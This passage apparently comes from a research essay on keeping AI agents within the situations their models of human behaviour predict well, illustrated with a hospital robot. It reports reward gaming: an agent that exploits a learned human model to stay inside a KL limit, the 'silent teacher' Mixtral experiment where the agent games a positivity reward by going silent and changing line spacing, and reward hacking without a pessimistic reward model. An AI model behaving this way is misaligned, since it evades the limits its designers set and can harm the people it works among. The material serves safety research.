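In practice, the two estimates are often hard to tell apart. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes an ensemble of image classifiers whose estimates of randomness and ignorance were almost perfectly correlated. The two estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, which should be a matter of ignorance, and at predicting where human labelers would disagree, which should be a matter of randomness.

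*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that common methods overestimate randomness and underestimate ignorance when a model has a bias they don't account for. A penalty based only on estimated ignorance could then be too small where the human model is biased, which is where the robot could exploit it.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) explains one way this can happen. Suppose nurses almost always clear the corridor on half of all wards and almost never do on the other half, and the hospital doesn't know which kind of ward it has. An ideal ensemble would contain models of both kinds, and their disagreement would reflect the hospital's uncertainty. But the prediction with the lowest training error is 50 percent, so ordinary training leads every member to predict that. The disagreement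 disappears, and uncertainty about the ward looks like randomness in the nurses' behavior. The paper also shows that where the data don't settle the prediction, disagreement can depend mainly on the members' random starting points, whose scale is a technical setting.

Suh and colleagues criticize role-played people for being predictable, and this predictability may hide both kinds of uncertainty. Five role-played nurses who always responded in the same way would show little randomness and little disagreement, however wrong they were. In Zerhoudi's study, the variation in one simulator's repeated answers was usually almost no help in detecting its errors in comparing countries. For five of the six simulators, this variation identified bad estimates only 51 to 58 percent of the time, while disagreement between simulators identified them 75 to 80 percent of the time.

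*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) makes some progress on separating ignorance from randomness by training different parts of a network to estimate them. One part learns from the model's prediction errors and the other from cases that stay ambiguous even to people. On five benchmarks, this made the two estimates much less correlated without making the predictions worse. The estimate of randomness followed the disagreement among human annotators, and the estimate of ignorance responded more to errors and missing data.

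Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) report in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that researchers still have no agreed definition of either quantity. They released 13 partly artificial datasets with known correct values, so that others can test their methods directly. The correct values for a ward are not known. Annotators can label the same example many times to show how much they differ, but a corridor is rarely blocked twice in the same way with the same nurses on duty.

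## Can the agent be kept where the human model is accurate?

No method yet keeps an agent reliably within the situations that its human model predicts well. Penalizing unusually large actions helped a search engine that had trained with simulated shoppers, but the size of an action is only a rough guide to where a simulation is accurate. Holding the agent close to a learned model of human behavior can also fail, because an optimizer can exploit the small probabilities that such a model gives to things people never do. An agent that asks for help when plausible models disagree avoids this problem in theory, and a simplified version has worked in games and with simulated robots. New human data can correct the model, but usually only after the agent has acted on the error. None of the agents in these experiments had an impact penalty.

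### Penalizing unusual actions

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulation of the online shopping platform Taobao to train its search engine. They let an engine that acted at random serve some real shoppers and recorded about 400 million interactions. From these they learned a model of shoppers, who respond to each page of results by buying something, turning the page or leaving. The new engine chose a list of numbers that set how it ranked products, and it earned a reward of 1 for each purchase.

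A strong learning algorithm easily overfitted, doing well with the simulated shoppers and poorly with real ones. The simulation was more accurate when the new engine behaved like the one that had produced the data. Designers often can't measure that similarity, because they no longer have the old engine. But Shi and colleagues noticed that most of the recorded actions had a small norm, which is the length of the list of numbers when treated as a vector. They therefore reduced the reward for larger actions:

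r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

With their settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action with a norm of up to 0.01 keeps its full reward, and one with a norm of 1.01 keeps half.

On the real platform, the engine trained with this penalty consistently sold more than the one trained without it. The penalized engine also brought in over 2 percent more revenue than two engines trained on the same records by supervised learning. Shoppers bought something on 10.1 percent of its pages, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for the supervised engines. Only the comparison with the unpenalized engine isolates the effect of the penalty, because the supervised engines never trained in the simulation.

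The method worked because large actions happened to be unfamiliar ones. On a hospital ward, an action's size may not indicate how familiar it is. A robot can park across a corridor with only a small movement, yet the nurses may never have seen one do that. A trip to the far end of the building is a large movement but routine.

The formula would also need to change for an agent with an impact penalty. Taobao's rewards were never negative, but a plan with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 5 scores −4. Dividing by 2 for an unusual action would raise that score to −2, making a bad plan look better. The designer could avoid this by dividing only the task reward, or by subtracting a fixed amount for unusual actions.

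### Holding the agent close to human behavior

A more direct restriction is to compare the agent's behavior with a person's. If the hospital robot did only what a human porter might do, the nurses would mostly find themselves in situations that recordings of the ward already contain, and the model of the nurses would have data on them. Designers can enforce this with a limit on the KL divergence between the robot's policy π and a model β of the porter:

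KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/β(a))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the porter would wait at a blocked door half the time and the robot always waits, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. If the robot always does something that the porter does once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 6.9 nats. It is infinite if the robot ever does something that has zero probability under β. With a perfect model of the porter, restricting the divergence would therefore rule out anything the porter never does. Developers of language models commonly use this kind of restriction in reinforcement learning.

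β is learned, and Cohen and colleagues point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a model of a person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. If a porter never leaves equipment across a corridor and the model puts the chance at 1 percent, the model is still good, since the porter's divergence from it is only about 0.01 nats. A robot that blocks the corridor 1 percent of the time matches the model exactly, so its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the real porter is infinite.

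More careful modelling wouldn't necessarily remove that 1 percent. Suppose the recordings contain no power cuts. The hypothesis that the porter would carry on as usual during a power cut then fits them as well as the hypothesis that he would leave everything in the corridor. A Bayesian predictor weighs hypotheses by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they fit the data, so it can favor the first only because it is simpler. If describing the exception takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, and that ratio stays the same however many ordinary days the hospital records.

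An optimizer can make the unlikely hypothesis come true by accepting a one-time penalty. Raising the hypothesis's probability from one in a million to certainty incurs about 14 nats. The penalty doesn't recur because the predictor uses the robot's behavior so far as evidence of what the porter is like. After the robot has left a few things in the corridor, the predictor assigns a high probability to it leaving more, so continuing adds almost no penalty.

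The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor that covers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Once an event happens for the first time, there is a policy that comes as close as desired to the highest score achievable according to the predictor, while its total divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the score, the event and a number that combines the target score with the predictor's record so far. It does not depend on how safely the people in the data behaved, how long the agent will operate or how much training data there is.

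More data helps only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The theorem covers any suitably scaled score that a program can calculate, including a reward minus a measured impact. But if calculating the impact required a large learned model of nurses, the score would take far more bits to describe, and the limit on the divergence would be much higher. The theorem is therefore less alarming for that kind of score than for a simple sum of rewards, but it gives no reason to think the restriction would work.

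### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as rated by another model from 0 to 1. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The original Mixtral, which had learned to predict human text, also served as the reference for the KL limit, which was either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

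With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. With 10 nats, it drifted toward empty replies but couldn't sustain them as consistently.

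A budget of 10 nats lets the agent make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent probably exceeded its limit when measured against the people the model imitates, even though it stayed within the limit when measured against the model.

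They then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Making the conversations longer without raising the budget lowered the average divergence per word, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer who monitors only the average could therefore miss the change.

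The experiment used one older model, no real students, and a language model as the judge. It also leaves a step of the theory untested. In the theorem, the agent's new behavior is simple because a short program can search for the highest score. Silence in the experiment is simple for a different reason, and it happened to score well. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can push a predictor of human text into a simple pattern that people rarely show, while incurring only a small penalty.

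Neural networks can also have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each of these clones predicted an average action and a standard deviation σ. σ should have grown in situations unlike the demonstrations, but it shrank almost to zero. For predictions of this type, the KL divergence includes the agent's squared distance from the clone's average action, divided by 2σ², so a tenfold fall in σ makes that part 100 times as large. The penalty therefore forced the agent to copy the clone most closely in situations where the clone's predictions were unreliable.

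Rudner and colleagues solved this with a different type of model, whose σ does grow in unfamiliar situations, and their agents learned much better. But a larger σ also weakens the penalty. This would loosen the restriction on an agent that might exploit a human model in the situations where the designers know least about what people would do.

Some researchers have dropped the restriction and made the predicted score conservative instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models against a reward model tuned to avoid overestimates. The language models performed better without a KL penalty than with one, even though they moved far from the original model. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty led to reward hacking. In an impact penalty, the equivalent of this pessimism is the uncertainty margin, which protects against exploitation only if it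 is large enough.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I might never do." Their proposal relies on an imitator from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

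The table applies this to a porter at a blocked door.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Take another route | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Push the obstacle aside | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks for help one time in five. If the designers limited the robot's divergence from the average instead, always pushing the obstacle aside would use 2.7 nats, well within a budget of 10. With the lowest values, pushing has infinite divergence.

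The guarantee holds if the true description of the porter is among the plausible models. Then the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to an action can't be higher than the porter's real probability of taking it. A robot within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the porter, so it never does anything the porter would never do.

The imitator ranks the models by their weight after seeing the data and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model started with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is safer but leads to more questions.

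Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the questions become rare. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

This limit is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate forever, but the limit can be enormous. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the true model stays in the set with a probability of at least 90 percent, and the limit is almost 5 trillion. The theorem would therefore allow the imitator to ask at every step for almost 5 trillion steps.

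It did far better in a small example, where the imitator had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked her an average of 487 times per run. Clients needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, and it asked on about 4 percent of those steps.

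The guarantee fails if none of the models describes the person correctly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is unrealistic in many settings. The method also takes far too much computation to run with large models, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They thought an ensemble might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't recommend one without strong reasons to think it covers every plausible way the person might behave.

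*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related rule that takes little compute. The rule picks one of several models at random and draws a candidate from it. It then averages the lowest few probabilities that the models assign to the candidate, divides that by the average of all of them, and accepts the candidate with the resulting probability. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.7, and the rule averages the lowest two, it accepts the action only 4 percent of the time. After a fixed number of rejections, it gives no answer. Several harmless language models may have almost no long answers in common, so the rule could reject nearly everything. It is better suited to short lists of options, such as the routes a robot could take.

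### A version that works in simulation

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes the most similar practical method. Its imitator follows a clone of an expert and compares the clone's choices with those of other models that also fit the training data. Once any one model's total disagreement with the clone exceeds a set amount, the imitator hands over to the expert. Goel and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks after changing the conditions, for example by making a pendulum 40 percent heavier. The table shows how much of the gap between the clone and the expert the imitator closed.

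| Task | Gap closed after the change | Runs with a handover before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 51% | 1.6% |

The results depended heavily on whether the models could disagree. For the walker, the researchers trained the checking models to fit the old data but differ from the clone in the new conditions. With ordinary clones instead, the share of the gap closed fell from 51 to 16 percent. In a version of Freeway where the expert had done the same thing in every training situation, ordinary clones never disagreed, so the imitator never asked for help. The five models of nurses that all lacked data on blocked corridors had the same problem.

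The method also requires information about which new situations matter. Goel and colleagues supplied recordings of the expert in the changed conditions, with the expert's actions removed. A hospital could use video from a new wing, but it would have no video of how staff behave around a robot that hasn't arrived. A handover can also come too late. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start, the imitator closed none of the gap, because everything after the shove resembled familiar situations.

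The experts in these tests were other programs, which took over instantly and without disruption. On a ward, each request for help interrupts someone, and that interruption is part of the impact the designers want to limit.

### Applying the idea to a baseline

The cautious imitator predicts what the agent itself should do, but an impact baseline predicts what other people would have done. Simply taking the lowest probability doesn't work for such a baseline. Suppose three plausible models put the chance that nurses will move a drip stand while the robot is idle at 80, 60 and 5 percent. If the robot moves the stand, the lowest value is the cautious choice because it gives an impact of 0.95, while the average gives 0.52. But if the robot blocks the nurses from moving the stand, the lowest value gives an impact of only 0.05, although the robot may have prevented something that was 80 percent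 likely.

The robot can avoid this by using the highest impact that any model predicts, as a worst-case ensemble does. That impact is 0.95 for moving the stand and 0.8 for blocking the nurses. If one of the models is correct, the penalty is never too small. To follow the cautious imitator, the robot would also keep every model that the data haven't made implausible and ask for help when their predictions differ widely.

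Asking is harder when the human model is used as a baseline, though. When the imitator asks the porter what to do, he can demonstrate it, but nobody can demonstrate what the nurses would have done without the robot while the robot is working. The nearest equivalent is for the robot to stop and let the hospital record what happens next. This provides a real observation for the stepwise inaction baseline but doesn't help with the initial inaction baseline, because the nurses are already reacting to what the robot did earlier.

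Without such pauses, the set of plausible models may never shrink. A model loses weight only when it predicts badly, and two models that differ only about idle hours make the same predictions about all other hours. The robot would have to keep asking, or keep incurring the larger penalty, until someone observed an idle hour.

### Collecting new data as the agent changes

The remaining approach is to let the agent enter new situations and update the human model to cover them. The hospital trains a robot against its model of the nurses, puts the robot on the ward, records how the nurses respond, retrains the model with the recordings, and retrains the robot. The hospital repeats this whenever the robot's behavior changes.

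Imitation learning has a well-established version of this loop, described in *Physical AI*. An expert labels the situations that the learned policy gets into, so the data cover the policy's own mistakes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review a result by Ross and Bagnell that shows how much this can help. If a clone makes an error on a fraction ε of the expert's own situations, the upper limit on its errors over T steps is T²ε. A better training procedure reduces this limit to Tε when mistakes are roughly recoverable. Over an hour with 360 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit falls from about 130 errors to 0.36.

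A model of people also becomes less accurate over time. Shi and colleagues trained a search engine with simulated shoppers modeled on one day's data, then tested it with shoppers modeled on data from a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over a random engine shrank over that time. When the training shoppers were built by behavior cloning, the engine did worse than random after a month. The advantage shrank less with the researchers' own method, which trained the simulated shoppers together with a simulated search engine so that they learned to respond to more than one way of ranking products.

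More recordings don't help if they leave out why people acted as they did. Shang, Qin and colleagues (2019) studied this problem among drivers for the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing in *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*. Drivers act on information that the company doesn't record, and a hidden cause that affects both the company's recommendations and the drivers' responses can make one appear to cause the other. On a ward, a manager might send the robot out on busy mornings and also tell the nurses to clear the corridor. A model fitted to the recordings could learn that nurses clear the corridor because the robot is coming, and another year of the same recordings would only strengthen that error. Shang and colleagues added a simulated hidden influence to their model and got better recommendations in the real service. A hospital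 could also vary the robot's schedule at random, which would break the link between the robot's trips and the manager's instructions.

Recent work on language-model assistants uses only parts of the loop. Phan and colleagues trained their simulated user on human conversations, then froze it while the agent learned. They consider collecting human conversations throughout training too expensive and too hard to reproduce. The human data did make the simulated user's difficulty for the agent more realistic. The same customer-service agent's success rate with purpose-built simulators was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people, while with general models it was at least 14.9 points off. Suh and colleagues fitted a second simulator to later conversations, but used it only for testing.

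*EAU* (2026) does change the simulated user during training. A separate AI agent examines the training conversations and rewrites parts of the simulator, which can correct faults such as simulated users who leak the answer. These changes are based on conversations with simulated users, so they add no information about how real people would respond. None of these three projects repeatedly collected new human reactions as its agent changed.

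The loop would also correct only the predictions of what nurses do with the robot present, because every new recording shows them working around it. An impact baseline has to predict what they would have done had the robot never come. After a year, even a day with the robot switched off may not show this, since nurses may have moved their equipment or changed their routes to suit it. A similar ward without a robot would be a better source of data for the baseline.

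The correction also comes late. Suppose a hospital retrains its delivery robot's model every week, and the model wrongly predicts that nobody will mind if the robot blocks a corridor. If the robot does this on 12 deliveries a day, it will block the corridor 84 times before the first correction. Retraining every day would reduce this to 12, but the model would then have only 12 examples to learn from, and the retrained robot might exploit a different error the next day. A short trial on one ward, with someone ready to intervene, would limit the damage.

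This is acceptable if the harm is a delayed lunch, but not if someone can't get a bed to the operating room. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees in learning theory assume an agent can recover from any mistake, which lets it try everything. But a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Their agent instead asks a mentor before acting in any situation too different from those it has seen. They prove that both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero over time.

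The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that similar situations call for similar actions. The agent also needs a great deal of experience when situations differ in many ways. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many steps when one number describes each situation, and about 4 million times as many when it takes ten numbers.

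But the mentor's task is easier than supplying a baseline. A nurse can tell the robot not to park in front of the operating room even if she doesn't know whether she would have moved the drip stands that morning had the robot stayed in its dock.
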